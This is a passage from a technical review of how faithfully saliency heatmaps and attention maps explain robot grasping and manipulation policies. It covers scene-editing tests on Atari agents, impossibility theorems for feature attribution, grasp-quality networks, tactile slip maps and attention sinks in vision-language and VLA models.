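Only the participants who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the faulty classifier. The heatmaps had some use, since unwarned participants who saw them gave the faulty classifier a 3 and the normal one a 4. But a 3 is noncommittal, and nobody should rely on such a rating to keep a faulty robot out of service. For visible shortcuts, Adebayo and colleagues advise making maps of inputs that contain the suspected cue, for the output that the cue favours, which an engineer can do only after guessing the fault.

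### Editing the scene

The strongest test is to change the physical scene instead of editing the image. If a heatmap suggests that a robot arm is using a mug's handle to guide its movement, an engineer can turn the mug and watch how the arm responds. The camera then takes a real picture, with the right shadows and no grey squares covering parts of the scene.

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, applied this idea to agents that play Atari games. They first reviewed how other researchers had interpreted saliency maps of such agents, collecting 46 claims from 11 papers in a pool of 90. Every claim treated the bright areas as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also explained the agent's behaviour. Only three had any further experimental support. For one of those three, researchers who suspected that an agent had memorised its route through *Ms. Pac-Man* added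 an extra pellet right next to the route. The agent ignored the pellet and carried on as in training, which supported their suspicion.

Some of the other claims were hard to test. One was that an agent had noticed a diver but misunderstood it as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues could not see how to disprove a "misunderstanding", though one could at least replace the diver with an enemy and see whether the agent behaves the same way. To make claims testable, they recommend a fixed form: a certain object is salient, which implies that the agent has learned to represent something about it, which results in a certain behaviour.

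They wrote three hypotheses in this form and tested them in ToyBox, a version of the games that lets researchers move any object. They made maps from gradients, from blurring small regions, and from masking whole objects.

The best-known hypothesis was that agents learn to aim at tunnels in *Breakout*, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Good agents often dig a tunnel through the wall so that the ball bounces around behind it, and the tunnel lights up on the saliency map. If the hypothesis is right, a tunnel somewhere else should light up too. Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways and found that the tunnel became less salient when it moved left and more salient when it moved right. Moving the ball and paddle along with the tunnel didn't restore the pattern. The brightness seems to have depended on the tunnel's position, so either the agent had not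 learned a general habit of aiming at tunnels or the map was a poor guide to that habit.

The second hypothesis was that the agent playing *Amidar*, a maze game, used the displayed score to keep track of its place in a memorised route. The score was often as bright on the map as the player's figure. Atrey and colleagues froze the displayed score, reset it to zero every few steps, replaced it with random numbers, or made it count down from 3,000. The agent earned fewer points in each case, usually because it died early, yet the displayed score stayed about as bright as before. Changes in brightness correlated only weakly with changes in points earned, at 0.04 to 0.27 for the object-masking maps.

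The maps correctly identified the score as something the agent depended on, which few people would have guessed, and the edits confirmed it. But they couldn't show how the agent used the score or which changes to it would do harm. Very similar maps went with quite different behaviour. Atrey and colleagues count this against the maps, and they are right that the maps don't explain the behaviour.

The third hypothesis was that enemies in *Amidar* light up as they come close because the agent has learned to avoid them. Across 1,000 frames, the object-masking maps showed no consistent relation between an enemy's brightness and its distance from the agent. The maps made by blurring showed a weak tendency for closer enemies to be brighter, with correlations of −0.19 to −0.32. This tendency largely disappeared when the researchers moved the enemies nearer or further away, and only one of the five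 enemies still showed a significant effect (−0.13).

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are good for suggesting hypotheses but not for confirming them. Their tunnel and enemy experiments are limited, though, because they edited the scene and measured how the map changed, not how the agent's behaviour changed. Testing whether an agent aims at tunnels would require recording where it sends the ball.

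Scene edits can also change more than the engineer intends. Atrey and colleagues borrow the term "fat-hand" for an edit, such as moving the player in a game, that disturbs other relevant things. Turning a mug moves its shadow and may put the handle out of reach, so the robot arm might move differently for a reason unrelated to what the network recognised. The usual remedy is to make several edits that share only the change of interest. This takes time, and on a public road it may be too dangerous.

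### What some scores can't reveal

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that a method still needs testing even if it has two popular mathematical properties, completeness and linearity. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in the model's output from a baseline. It is linear if, when a model adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, the best-known method based on Shapley values.

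The problem appears even with a single input. Suppose its value is 1 in the real scene and 0 in the baseline, and three networks all output 0 at the baseline and 1 in the real scene. As the input increases from 0 to 1, the first network's output rises steadily and is still rising at the end. The second network's output reaches 1 early and levels off. The third network's output rises to 2, then falls, and is still falling when the input reaches 1. Completeness requires the input's score to be 1 − 0 = 1 in all three networks, yet a slightly larger input would raise the first output, leave the second unchanged and lower the third.

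Bilodeau and colleagues showed that this happens very generally. Someone who has only an input's score can't be sure of beating a coin toss when deciding between any two ways the output might respond to small changes in that input, such as rising or falling. More exactly, the worst-case rates of correct answers for networks that respond one way and networks that respond the other add up to at most 1, which is what guessing achieves.

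The theorem applies only if the method is complete and linear and the baseline lies outside the range of changes the engineer is asking about, as a black image normally does. The family of possible networks must also include piecewise linear functions, which is true of ordinary ReLU networks. The result is about the worst case, so it doesn't prove that scores fail for the networks that training produces.

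Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of three image collections and changed single pixels by up to 10% of their range. They tested how well heatmap scores predicted whether brightening a pixel would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that pixel. Integrated gradients and SHAP did about as well as guessing. So did plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which the theorem doesn't cover. This is less damaging for robotics than it sounds, because people don't read heatmaps one pixel at a time. The theorem extends to groups of pixels, but the experiment provides little evidence on whether a red area the size of a handle is informative.

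Plain gradients still reliably show the effect of sufficiently small changes, and most methods work for linear models. An engineer can also run the model repeatedly with different inputs, without using the scores. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to find out whether ten pixels matter, with no false alarms and over 90% of real effects detected. This assumes that the output never changes faster than the input, and the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Testing a few specific edits takes far fewer runs, so it helps to decide on the question first.

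*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a related result with simpler functions, where a single group of correlated inputs is enough to make separate scores fail. It also finds that one score for the whole group can succeed. In the max(a, b) example, the handle and rim would get one score together, and removing both does take the output from 1 to 0.

### Judging maps without a correct answer

For a working robot, there is usually no planted shortcut and no correct map to compare with. Rawal and colleagues set out three principles for evaluating explanations in this situation. The evaluation shouldn't favour the same explanation for every input, it shouldn't favour the same explanation for every model, and its result shouldn't depend on how the model responds to unrealistic inputs. Measuring overlap with a hand-drawn box violates the second principle, because the box is the same for every model. Deletion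 with grey squares violates the third, because it creates unrealistic inputs. Rawal and colleagues add that deletion tests may favour explanation methods that themselves work by deletion.

Their alternative, AXE, takes the few inputs that an explanation ranks highest and measures how well those inputs alone predict the model's output across real data, so it needs no altered inputs. An explanation that picks out useless inputs gets a low score. Rawal and colleagues report that AXE detected a model built to hide its use of a protected attribute, such as race, from explanation methods. They developed it for tables of data and yes-or-no predictions, so using it on camera images would take further work.

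AXE can give a high rating to a map that highlights an input which predicts the output without influencing it, and this weakness matters a great deal for robots. If a mug always stood on the same coaster in the recorded data, the coaster's position would predict the arm's movement as well as the mug's does, so AXE would rate a map of the coaster as highly as a map of the mug. Moving the mug off its coaster would show which of the two influences the arm, but that scene is suspect under the third principle because nothing like it occurs in the data. The principle makes sense for grey squares, which no robot will ever meet, but less sense for a mug on a bare table, which a robot in somebody's kitchen will meet sooner or later.

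## What do heatmaps show about a robot's choice of grasp?

A robot that plans grasps with a neural network usually rates many possible grasps and carries out the highest-rated one. Engineers often draw the ratings as a coloured map over the object. This grasp-quality map looks like a saliency heatmap, but it shows where the network would grasp, not why. Explaining the choice would mean finding out what in the image made the network rate one grasp above the others, and researchers have hardly begun to test this.

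### Two ways to choose a grasp

*Dex-Net 2.0* (Mahler, Liang and colleagues, 2017) presents GQ-CNN, a network that rates one grasp at a time. A separate program first searches the depth image for several hundred candidate grasps, each a pair of points on opposite sides of an object where the gripper's two fingers could press towards each other. For each candidate, the software rotates and shifts the image to centre the grasp and align the fingers' closing direction with the middle row. It then crops the image and scales the crop to 32 by 32 pixels. GQ-CNN uses this crop and the gripper's distance from the camera to estimate the probability that the grasp will succeed.

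The training data consisted of 6.7 million simulated examples. A grasp counted as successful if, according to a physics calculation, it would hold despite small errors in position and friction, and if the gripper wouldn't hit the object or the table. When a real robot tried the chosen grasps on eight awkwardly shaped objects from the training set, 93% succeeded.

*Closing the Loop for Robotic Grasping* (Morrison, Corke and Leitner, 2018) introduced GG-CNN, a network that needs no candidate grasps. It takes a depth image of 300 by 300 pixels and outputs a grasp quality, an angle and a gripper width for every pixel. The robot reaches for the pixel with the highest quality, using the angle and width given there. Each run takes 6 milliseconds, so the robot can correct its aim while the object moves.

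GG-CNN produces a map of grasp quality, which Morrison and colleagues describe as the chance of success, but the network learned quality from human labels. Its training images came from a collection of 885 pictures on which people had drawn rectangles to mark good grasps. The target quality was 1 in the central third of each rectangle and 0 everywhere else, so a handle that nobody had marked counted as a bad place to grasp even if the gripper could have held it. If the map is red on a mug's handle, meaning high quality, the handle resembles places that people marked. A sensible map shows an engineer that the training worked, but not which parts of the image produced the high value.

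### What a saliency map of the winning grasp would add

GQ-CNN scores each candidate grasp from its own crop of the image, so a saliency heatmap of the highest score would show which pixels in that crop mattered to the score. Pixels outside the crop can't affect that score, but they can change the robot's choice by giving another candidate a higher one. The choice also depends on the program that proposes the candidates. If that program never proposed a grasp on the object's handle, no heatmap of the network can explain why the robot grasped the rim instead.

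Suppose the network gives a mug's handle and rim these scores:

handle grasp = 0.5t + 0.4h

rim grasp = 0.5t + 0.3r

Here t measures how much free table there is around the mug, and h and r measure how clearly the handle and the rim stand out. If all three are 1, the scores are 0.9 and 0.8, and the robot grasps the handle. A heatmap of the winning score leaves out the rim and makes the free table look most important, even though the free table helped both grasps equally. As with the "mug" and "bowl" scores, a map of the difference, here 0.4h − 0.3r, solves this by showing that the handle increased the winning grasp's lead and the rim reduced it. If r rose to 1.4, the rim grasp would win with 0.92, but the heatmap of the handle grasp would not change.

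GQ-CNN crops the camera image at a different position and angle for each grasp, so an engineer comparing the winning grasp with the runner-up has to rotate and shift both heatmaps back onto the image before subtracting one from the other. Each score also depends on the gripper's distance from the camera, which a map over the image doesn't show. With GG-CNN, the runner-up is usually the pixel next to the winner, which is practically the same grasp, so it makes more sense to compare the winner with the best pixel on another part of the mug.

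GG-CNN's angle and width need heatmaps of their own, and the one for the angle requires some care. A two-fingered grasp looks the same after half a turn, so the network outputs s and c, the sine and cosine of twice the angle, and software converts them into the angle φ. The slope of φ for any input pixel is:

slope of φ = (c × slope of s − s × slope of c) / (2(s² + c²))

At an angle of 0, s is 0 and c is 1, so the slope of φ is half the slope of s, and the slope of c drops out. A heatmap of the cosine output would then highlight pixels where small changes have no effect on the gripper's rotation. At 45 degrees, the slope of the sine output drops out instead. The engineer should therefore compute the gradient of the angle itself.

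All these heatmaps are valid only while the winning pixel stays the same. If a change to the scene makes a pixel on the rim win instead, the gripper's angle jumps to the one for that grasp, and the gradient at the old pixel can't be used to predict the jump.

Preprocessing also affects the result. Morrison and colleagues subtract the average depth from each image, so an all-zero baseline for integrated gradients represents a flat surface at the average distance. Suppose a mug fills 10% of the image and is 10 cm closer to the camera than the table. Removing the mug raises the average depth by 1 cm, which lowers the value of every table pixel by 1 cm. An engineer who edits the image after the subtraction would miss this effect.

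### Faults that showed up without a heatmap

The same researchers later found two faults in GG-CNN by watching the robot. For *EGAD! an Evolved Grasping Analysis Dataset* (2020), Morrison, Corke and Leitner 3D-printed 49 objects that ranged from simple to complex and from easy to hard to grasp. A robot tried to pick up each one 20 times and succeeded in 58% of the 980 attempts.

On long objects, the network tended to place the fingers across the long axis. One object had sloping sides where the fingers closed, so these grasps often failed, although its flat ends would have given a stable hold. Morrison and colleagues thought the training data was the likely cause, because people had mostly labelled long objects with this kind of grasp, but they didn't retrain the network to check. A heatmap for the angle might well have highlighted the object's long edges, which would have looked sensible.

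The robot also grasped several simple objects too close to the top. The system uses the depth at the centre of the grasp to calculate how far to lower the gripper. GG-CNN doesn't output this distance, so no heatmap of quality, angle or width could have revealed the problem.

### Gradients as part of the controller

Ku, Learned-Miller and Grupen (2016), in *Associating Grasp Configurations with Hierarchical Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*, used gradients to position the hand of Robonaut-2, a humanoid robot. They used a network that could already classify photographs, without changing its weights. When the camera image contained a box, a filter in the fifth layer responded to the overall shape. A backward pass from the strongest response identified the fourth-layer filters that contributed to it, such as one for a corner. Another pass identified the edges of that corner in the third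 layer. A final pass located these features in the image, and the depth camera supplied their positions in space.

The researchers also recorded 120 demonstrated grasps on 12 boxes and cylinders, which gave the usual offset between each feature and the hand. Fourth-layer features then set the target for the whole hand, and third-layer features set the targets for the thumb and index finger.

This trace is faithful in one respect, because the controller uses the traced points to position the fingers. It doesn't explain why the fifth-layer filter responded to the object. The method also averages the locations of each response into a single point, so two equally strong edges would produce a point between them.

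In tests on 24 cluttered scenes, the full method failed in 2, while a version that used the same low-level filters without tying them to a fifth-layer filter failed in 20. A simpler version that used only the most active fifth-layer filter also failed in 2, so tracing the finer features seems to have helped mainly with precision. The average error for single objects was 1.7 cm with the full method and 2.1 cm with the simpler one.

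On the real robot, the method succeeded in 49 of 50 attempts with new objects, compared with 22 of 50 for a method that simply centred the hand on the object. These are good results for a controller, but Ku and colleagues were not trying to explain a grasp network that someone else had trained.

### Explaining why a grasp will fail

*Comparative Analysis of Post Hoc Explainable Methods for Robotic Grasp Failure Prediction* (Alvanpour, Acun and colleagues, 2025) compared explanation methods on models that used no images. The data came from nearly a million simulated grasps by a three-fingered hand. The two models, a single decision tree and a random forest of 300 trees, predicted whether a grasp was stable from the torque and velocity of each of the hand's nine joints. The forest missed about a third of the failures in the test data.

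The researchers explained the predictions with three methods. Tree-SHAP calculates Shapley values from the structure of the trees. TreeInterpreter follows a grasp's path through each tree and credits each change in the prediction to the measurement the tree used at that point. LIME fits a simple linear model to the predictions for altered inputs.

Alvanpour and colleagues compared the three most important measurements according to each method, mainly using a rank correlation called Kendall's tau. Tau is the number of pairs that two lists put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. Three measurements form three pairs, so two lists of the same three can score only 1, 0.33, −0.33 or −1. Swapping two neighbours in one of two identical lists lowers the score from 1 to 0.33.

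For the random forest, Tree-SHAP and TreeInterpreter had a median correlation of 1 when the model predicted a failure and 0.3 when it predicted a success. LIME's correlation with Tree-SHAP was between −0.3 and 0.3. For the single tree, all three methods had a median correlation of 1 on correctly predicted failures, but when the tree predicted a success, LIME and TreeInterpreter typically shared none of their top three measurements.

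Agreement between Tree-SHAP and TreeInterpreter is weak evidence that either is right, because both derive their scores from the same trees. All three methods pointed to the effort in the first joint of two fingers, which the researchers considered consistent with the hand's mechanics, so the explanation is plausible. But high effort might also be an early sign of a bad grasp rather than its cause, and the researchers didn't change the effort in the simulator to find out.

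Speed may matter more in practice. TreeInterpreter took about 0.002 seconds to explain each of the forest's predictions, Tree-SHAP took 0.08 seconds, and LIME took 4.7 seconds. LIME would probably be too slow to warn anyone before the object drops.

### Maps of a robot's fingertip

Some robots have a camera that films markers on a soft fingertip, which move as the fingertip presses against an object. In *Explainable Neural Networks for Incipient Slip Sensing in Robot Tactile Learning*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Polak (2023) made saliency maps for two networks that use these images to predict how close an object is to slipping. The networks output a safety margin from 100% (no slip) to 0% (the object slides). One network used the raw image, and the other used the difference between that image and one taken before contact.

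Polak judged the maps by three criteria. They should be sharp enough to pick out single markers, smooth enough to read, and faithful. Sharpness and smoothness concern only how a map looks. To measure faithfulness, the thesis adapted the deletion test to a network that predicts a number. If p is the original prediction and p′ is the prediction after masking some pixels, the score is:

score = (1 − |p − p′| / 100)²

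A prediction that moves from 20% to 60% gives 0.6² = 0.36. The final score is the average over the whole deletion process, and a lower one is better:

| Method | Network with difference images | Network with raw images |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| Poly-CAM, a sharper relative of Grad-CAM | 0.20 | 0.51 |

Poly-CAM scored best for both networks, and Polak concluded that it was the only method that met all three criteria. With raw images, its lead over Grad-CAM was much smaller than the spread of the scores, which was ±0.20 for Poly-CAM and ±0.10 for Grad-CAM.

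Grad-CAM's score of 0.33 is also misleading. Masking all the regions it had highlighted barely changed the prediction, and the score improved only when the deletion reached the centre of the image, which Grad-CAM had not highlighted. The thesis therefore recommends stopping the test once the highlighted regions are gone. It also points out that grey masks look unnatural and that a difference image without markers resembles one with no contact, for which the network would predict a margin near 100%. Removing enough markers in any order would therefore raise a low prediction considerably.

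The test used 42 images, three from each of 14 trials, with true safety margins of 0%, 20% and 40%. All came from the training set, and Polak chose trials in which the predictions were within 3 percentage points of the correct values. This selection is reasonable for studying what the networks had learned, but it leaves out the cases an engineer would most want to explain. The better network accounted for 89% of the variation in the safety margin with dry objects but only 66% with wet ones.

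The Poly-CAM maps highlighted markers where an expert would look, given the mechanics of contact. The thesis takes this as confirmation that the networks had learned the right features, but a plausible map and a faulty deletion test cannot establish that. Slip detection also begins only after the robot has chosen its grasp, so even a perfectly faithful map would explain how firmly the robot holds the object, not where it chose to grasp it.

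### Grad-CAM on policies that move the arm

Many robots use a single policy to move the arm and close the gripper, with no separate grasp planner. Developers may run Grad-CAM on the convolutional part of that policy. *FEWT* did this for two tasks, including passing a cube from one arm to the other. After the developers added a new module to the vision network, the red areas of the heatmaps became more concentrated on the objects.

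Rescaling a heatmap to its maximum can make the background look less influential even if it has lost no influence. Suppose the object's cell has a value of 4 and a background cell has a value of 3, so the background appears at 75% of the maximum. If the object's value rises to 12, the background appears at only 25%, though its value is still 3. A reader would need the unscaled values to tell whether the background now matters less.

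*Perception Stitching* computes its maps from the log-likelihood of a recorded action, so they may not explain the grasp that the policy would choose. If the person who recorded the action took a mug by the rim but the policy would take it by the handle, the map explains the probability that the policy assigns to the rim grasp. To explain the policy's choice, an engineer would have to compute the map from the action that the policy produces at the moment the gripper closes, preferably using only the part of the action that closes it.

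A heatmap over the camera image also can't show how much a policy relies on its other inputs. A policy that receives the joint angles and the object's coordinates as numbers may be able to pick up the object with the camera covered. If its heatmap stays bright on the robot's arm, an engineer could conclude that the policy follows the arm by sight, even though the joint angles already give the arm's position. The engineer could test this by blanking out the arm in the image and checking whether the movement changes.

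*Robots Pre-train Robots* measures how much an image encoder's heatmap overlaps with the object and gripper masks, and calls this "manipulation centricity". Encoders that score higher tend to do better at manipulation tasks. Training on robot videos could improve both the overlap and task performance, so this correlation doesn't show that the overlap causes the success.

The correlation is even less informative about individual grasps. Two policies could have the same overlap and the same success rate while one takes mugs by the handle and the other by the rim. A stronger test would cover the objects and gripper in some images and an equally large piece of background in others. If the overlap reflects what the policies use, covering the objects and gripper should lower success rates more for policies with high overlap than for those with low overlap. Comparing successful and failed attempts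 by the same policy would also help, since it would hold the encoder constant.

### The missing experiment

Hardly any published evidence shows that a heatmap faithfully explains why a robot chose one grasp over another, and work from 2025 and 2026 seems to have added little. *Generative Grasp Detection and Estimation with Concept Learning-based Safety Criteria* (Farhad, Abuibaid and colleagues, 2025) adds an explanation method to a system that detects tools and plans how to grasp them. The method links the features a network has learned to classes of object. Knowing which features identify a screwdriver may help to catch identification errors, but it doesn't explain why the robot grasps the screwdriver by the shaft.

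The lack of evidence is surprising because the basic experiment takes so little time. An engineer could divide GG-CNN's input image into 400 square patches, replace each in turn with the depth of the bare table, and record whether the chosen grasp moves. At 6 milliseconds per run, this would take 2.4 seconds. Dex-Net 2.0 takes about 0.8 seconds to plan a grasp, so it would need a little over five minutes. The engineer could then see which gradient heatmaps predict the effects of these edits, and check the most important edits with a real mug.

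## Why do robot attention maps light up on empty parts of the scene?

Attention maps for robots often have bright spots on a bare wall or an empty part of a table. Many of these spots are attention sinks, which receive high attention regardless of what they show. Engineers can now remove many sinks from a map, which makes it much easier to read but not necessarily more faithful to the model's computation.

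### Where surplus attention goes

An attention head's weights always add up to 1, so it must put weight on some patches of the image even when none are relevant. Suppose a head responds to gripper fingers and no finger is in view. If all 256 patches get a score of 0, each gets a weight of 1/256, and the head outputs the average of 256 irrelevant values.

If we now add a token that always scores 8 and has a value close to zero, it gets 2,981/3,237 of the attention, or 92%, because e⁸ is about 2,981 and the patches contribute 256 between them. The head then passes on almost nothing. If a finger comes into view and its patch scores 10, that patch gets 87% of the attention and the extra token drops to 12%. The extra token therefore turns the head off when no patch scores highly. The background in the earlier three-token example, with a weight of 0.8 and a value of 0, was a small sink of this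 kind.

Xiao and colleagues found in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2024) that language models give a disproportionate amount of attention to the first few tokens of a text, which they called attention sinks. Keeping those tokens' keys and values in memory allowed a model to process very long texts without further training. In *Beyond the Sink Interpretation*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026) summarise that a sink in a language model usually receives much attention but has a small value and little effect on the output. They cite a finding that the first token receives over 30% of the attention, on average, in more than 90% of the heads of several language models.

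Image models have a related problem. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2024), Darcet and colleagues found that vision transformers reuse some patches that contain little information, such as plain background, for internal computation. The vectors of these patches become unusually long, and the patches appear as bright specks on attention maps. Training the network with extra register tokens removed the specks. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) then showed that adding an untrained token to a network that is already trained can have the same effect, if software redirects the unusually large activations to it.

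The network may use a repurposed patch's token to store information, so the token behind a bright spot on a blank wall can affect the output even though the wall itself is irrelevant.

### The same cells in every frame

*One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin et al., 2026) describes a robot policy whose attention maps were almost useless because of attention sinks. The policy builds on π0.5 and was the team's entry for the 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge, in which a simulated two-armed robot does household tasks such as turning on a radio or cooking a meal. The robot has one camera on its head and one on each wrist, and the policy divides each image into 256 patches.

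To understand the robot's failures, the team drew the action tokens' attention over all three camera images at every step. They started from the model that won the previous year's challenge. Its maps lit up in the same few cells in all three images, in every frame of every episode. Maps averaged over whole episodes had a correlation of 0.97, so they hardly depended on what the robot was doing.

The team traced the problem to the policy's vision encoder. The encoder gives each image patch a position embedding, a learned vector for the patch's place in the grid. These vectors had an average length of 22, but one cell's was 313, mostly in a single channel. The encoder adds the same vector to a given cell whatever the camera sees, so this cell stood out in every picture. It received up to 29% of the attention on the right wrist camera's picture. The 12 brightest cells received 31.9% of all image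 attention, while an even split would give 12 cells out of 256 less than 5%.

Larchenko and colleagues gave the policy other places for surplus attention. They added eight register tokens per camera to the vision encoder, eight extra tokens to the language model that combines the inputs, and four to the part that generates actions. They also gave every attention layer in the language model and the action-generating part a built-in sink, which is a trainable key and value that belong to no token.

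Early in the main training run, the registers had barely changed and the same cells still had outsized embeddings. Perhaps those cells already worked well enough that further changes would have done little to reduce the training error. The team therefore edited the weights partway through the run, copying the position embeddings of the brightest cells into the registers and replacing each of those cells' embeddings with the average of its neighbours'. The training error rose briefly and recovered within a few hundred steps. After that, the maps followed the objects and the grippers.

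The published before-and-after pictures are hard to compare by eye because the first shows the robot turning on a radio, the second shows it making popcorn, and they use different colour scales. The second uses the brightest colour for every cell with at least four times the average attention, which could hide a remaining sink.

Larchenko and colleagues trained no comparison version without these changes, and they say they have no evidence that the changes improve the success rate. The new policy scored 0.371 on the previous year's 50 tasks, against its predecessor's 0.260, on a scale where 1 means meeting every goal condition. But it also had more training, demonstrations of 50 further tasks, and several bug fixes. The changes did give the team a debugging tool. They could also see how much attention went to each group of tokens, which a map over the image doesn't show.

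### Finding and removing sinks

The BEHAVIOR team found their sinks by looking at position embeddings, a method that won't work for every model. In *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026) looked for a more general sign of sinks in ten vision-language models from four families. None of the ten controls a robot, but VLA policies usually start from models of this type.

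Ten models were each asked questions about a small object in a large photograph, whose bounding box was known. A patch counted as a sink if it lay outside the box and received at least 100 times the attention it would get if image attention were spread evenly across all patches. At the layer where sinks were strongest, they received between 24% and 81% of the image attention in seven models, and 12% or less in the other three.

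The language model seems to matter more than the vision encoder here. InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B share an encoder but have different language models, and sinks received 2% of the image attention in the first and 24% in the second. In the BEHAVIOR policy, the sinks came from the encoder, so they can evidently arise in either part.

Every one of the ten models also has a text sink, a token in the prompt that takes much of the attention. Zhang and colleagues suspected that an image patch becomes a sink when its key points in the same direction as the text sink's key. They measured this as:

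similarity = cosine of the angle between (k − k̄) and (t − k̄)

Here k is the patch's key, t is the text sink's key, and k̄ is the average key of all the patches. Subtracting the average removes whatever the patches have in common. In all seven models with strong sinks, a randomly chosen sink patch had a higher similarity than a randomly chosen non-sink patch at least 99% of the time. Earlier work used the length of a token's internal vector instead, and with that measure the figure fell to 25% in one model.

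A 99% success rate still leaves many false alarms among thousands of patches. In Gemma-4-E2B, only 7% of the patches that this measure ranked highest were sinks.

The direction of the key also causes the attention. On 20 photographs, removing the text sink's direction from the image sinks' keys cut the image sinks' share of the image attention to zero, while removing a random direction left it unchanged. When Zhang and colleagues gave eight random patches the text sink's key, those patches received 91% to 97% of the image attention. With a random key of the same length, they received at most 9%. These tests covered four of the seven models. The other three, all from the Gemma-4 family, differed.

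To clean a map, they changed each sink's key only along the text sink's direction, setting that component to the median for all patches. They left the patch's value alone, so the model could still read its content. These are the results for the four models:

| Model | Largest share of image attention on one patch | Brightest patch is on the object | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 25% → 4% | 0% → 47% | 73% → 73% |
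| Qwen3-VL-4B | 24% → 5% | 0% → 41% | 73% → 73% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 34% → 5% | 0% → 72% | 71% → 68% |
| Pixtral-12B | 57% → 2% | 0% → 16% | 50% → 50% |

The answers hardly changed, even though the maps changed drastically. The freed attention went back to the text sink, which is why the title calls it "borrowed". The image sinks had held 29% to 77% of the image attention at the strongest layer but supplied only 3% to 16% of the attention output, because their value vectors were small.

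The edit isn't always harmless. Most layers of the Gemma-4 models can attend only to nearby tokens, so the question is too far away to reach the text sink, and a few image patches act as sinks instead. These patches have values of ordinary size, and the model uses them. Removing them changed the output of the largest Gemma-4 model considerably and barely cleaned its map. Two small models without strong sinks lost three and seven points of accuracy because the edit altered patches that only slightly resembled sinks. An engineer who wants to clean a robot's maps this way should first check that the edit doesn't change the robot's actions.

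### The dispute over π0.5's action tokens

Sinks can also appear among the actions a policy plans. One version of π0.5 plans 50 actions at a time and has a token for each. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VLA Knows Its Limits*, plotted the attention among these tokens and found it concentrated on the first and the last. They called these two tokens "radial action sinks" and suggested that the two anchor the actions in between.

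They used this pattern to decide how many of the planned actions the robot should carry out before planning again. They took the point where attention stops advancing along the sequence as the limit of what the model can reliably predict. On four groups of simulated tasks from LIBERO, this rule scored 0.1 to 0.5 points higher than the best fixed number of actions they found by searching. The gain in success is small, but the rule makes the search unnecessary.

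Wang and colleagues also saw very high attention on the first token of the instruction, in every layer. To find out whether the policy needed it, they blocked the action tokens from attending to any of the instruction's tokens. They describe the loss as marginal, which is true of a version that plans 10 actions at a time but not of the version that plans 50:

| LIBERO task group | 10 planned actions | 50 planned actions |
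|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 99.1% → 97.7% | 94.9% → 92.8% |
| Object | 98.8% → 99.5% | 97.1% → 93.7% |
| Goal | 97.2% → 96.1% | 92.7% → 81.7% |
| LIBERO-10 | 90.4% → 91.3% | 91.2% → 79.6% |

The paper lists the unmasked scores for 50 actions in two orders. The table follows the order in the paper's main results. With the other order, the two largest losses would be 15.4 and 13.1 points instead of 11.0 and 11.6. Even where masking lowered the score only slightly, the policy may still have used the instruction, because the image tokens can absorb its content in earlier layers. The test also masked all the instruction's tokens together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the first one.

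Zheng and colleagues replied to the claim about action tokens by testing one trained version of π0.5. They ran 50 episodes of each of five simulated kitchen tasks, such as closing a fridge. The first and last action tokens together received 5.4% of the attention among action tokens, compared with the 4.0% that two of 50 tokens would receive if attention were spread evenly.

This small excess came from the tokens' positions. The policy encodes each token's position in the sequence by rotating its query and key by a corresponding angle. Without this rotation, the excess in the first layer vanished. When the researchers gave the end positions to two tokens in the middle, those two received the extra attention. In deeper layers, the excess came mainly from the rotations in earlier layers.

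The two end tokens also lacked the small values of a typical sink. Their values were about as long as the average action token's, and they contributed around 1.5 times as much as the average to the attention output. Zheng and colleagues then changed the tokens in every layer and counted the successes:

| Change | Change in success rate |
|---|---|
| Mask the first and last tokens | +3.2 points |
| Set their values to zero | +2.8 points |
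| Replace their values with ones from another scene | −3.2 to −7.2 points |
| Replace the values of the third and fourth tokens | −28.4 points |
| Replace the values of the third and fifth tokens | −25.2 points |

The two positive changes are too small to distinguish from chance. Replacing the end tokens' values had a small negative effect with each of three other scenes, so the policy does depend on these values, but far less than on the others in the table. This may be partly because the robot carried out only the first five of the 50 actions before planning again, which included all the actions in the last two rows but not the last action. Replacing tokens from the unused middle of the plan would show how much this matters, but nobody has reported that test.

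The two papers disagree less than it seems. Wang and colleagues never claimed that the end tokens have small values, and Zheng and colleagues didn't test the rule for when to plan again. A bright position at the end of a plan can be a useful landmark for such a rule even if the brightness comes from the position encoding. Interpreting the brightness as the policy's confidence is harder to justify. Zheng and colleagues also replaced the attention among action tokens with a fixed pattern that depended only on the distance between tokens. On three tasks the policy did about as well as before, with 64 successes in 150 episodes compared with 58 originally, but it did clearly worse on two others.

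The beginning-of-sequence token, a marker with no content of its own, did look like a sink. It is probably the same token that Wang and colleagues saw as the first token of the instruction. In the second layer it received 78% of the action tokens' attention, while all the image tokens together received 1.2%. Its value vector in that layer had a length of 0.73, compared with a median of 12.5 for image tokens.

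Setting this value to zero raised the number of successes from 107 to 140 out of 250, a gain of 13.2 percentage points, although by the usual profile it should have had almost no effect. In a second run the gain was 6.0 points, from 114 to 129, just short of the usual standard for significance (p = 0.058). On five reversed tasks, such as opening the fridge instead of closing it, the gain was 7.6 points. Replacing the value with the same token's value from another task did not change the number of successes. The token therefore seems to add a nearly constant amount to the calculation, whatever the robot sees, and this policy happens to work better without it.

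Zheng and colleagues can't explain the gain and don't expect it to hold for other policies. The gain doesn't contradict the harmless removals in vision-language models, because those edits sent attention back to the text sink, which they left in place. But it does show that a token can have the attention and value typical of a sink and still affect what the robot does.

### Is a cleaned map more faithful?

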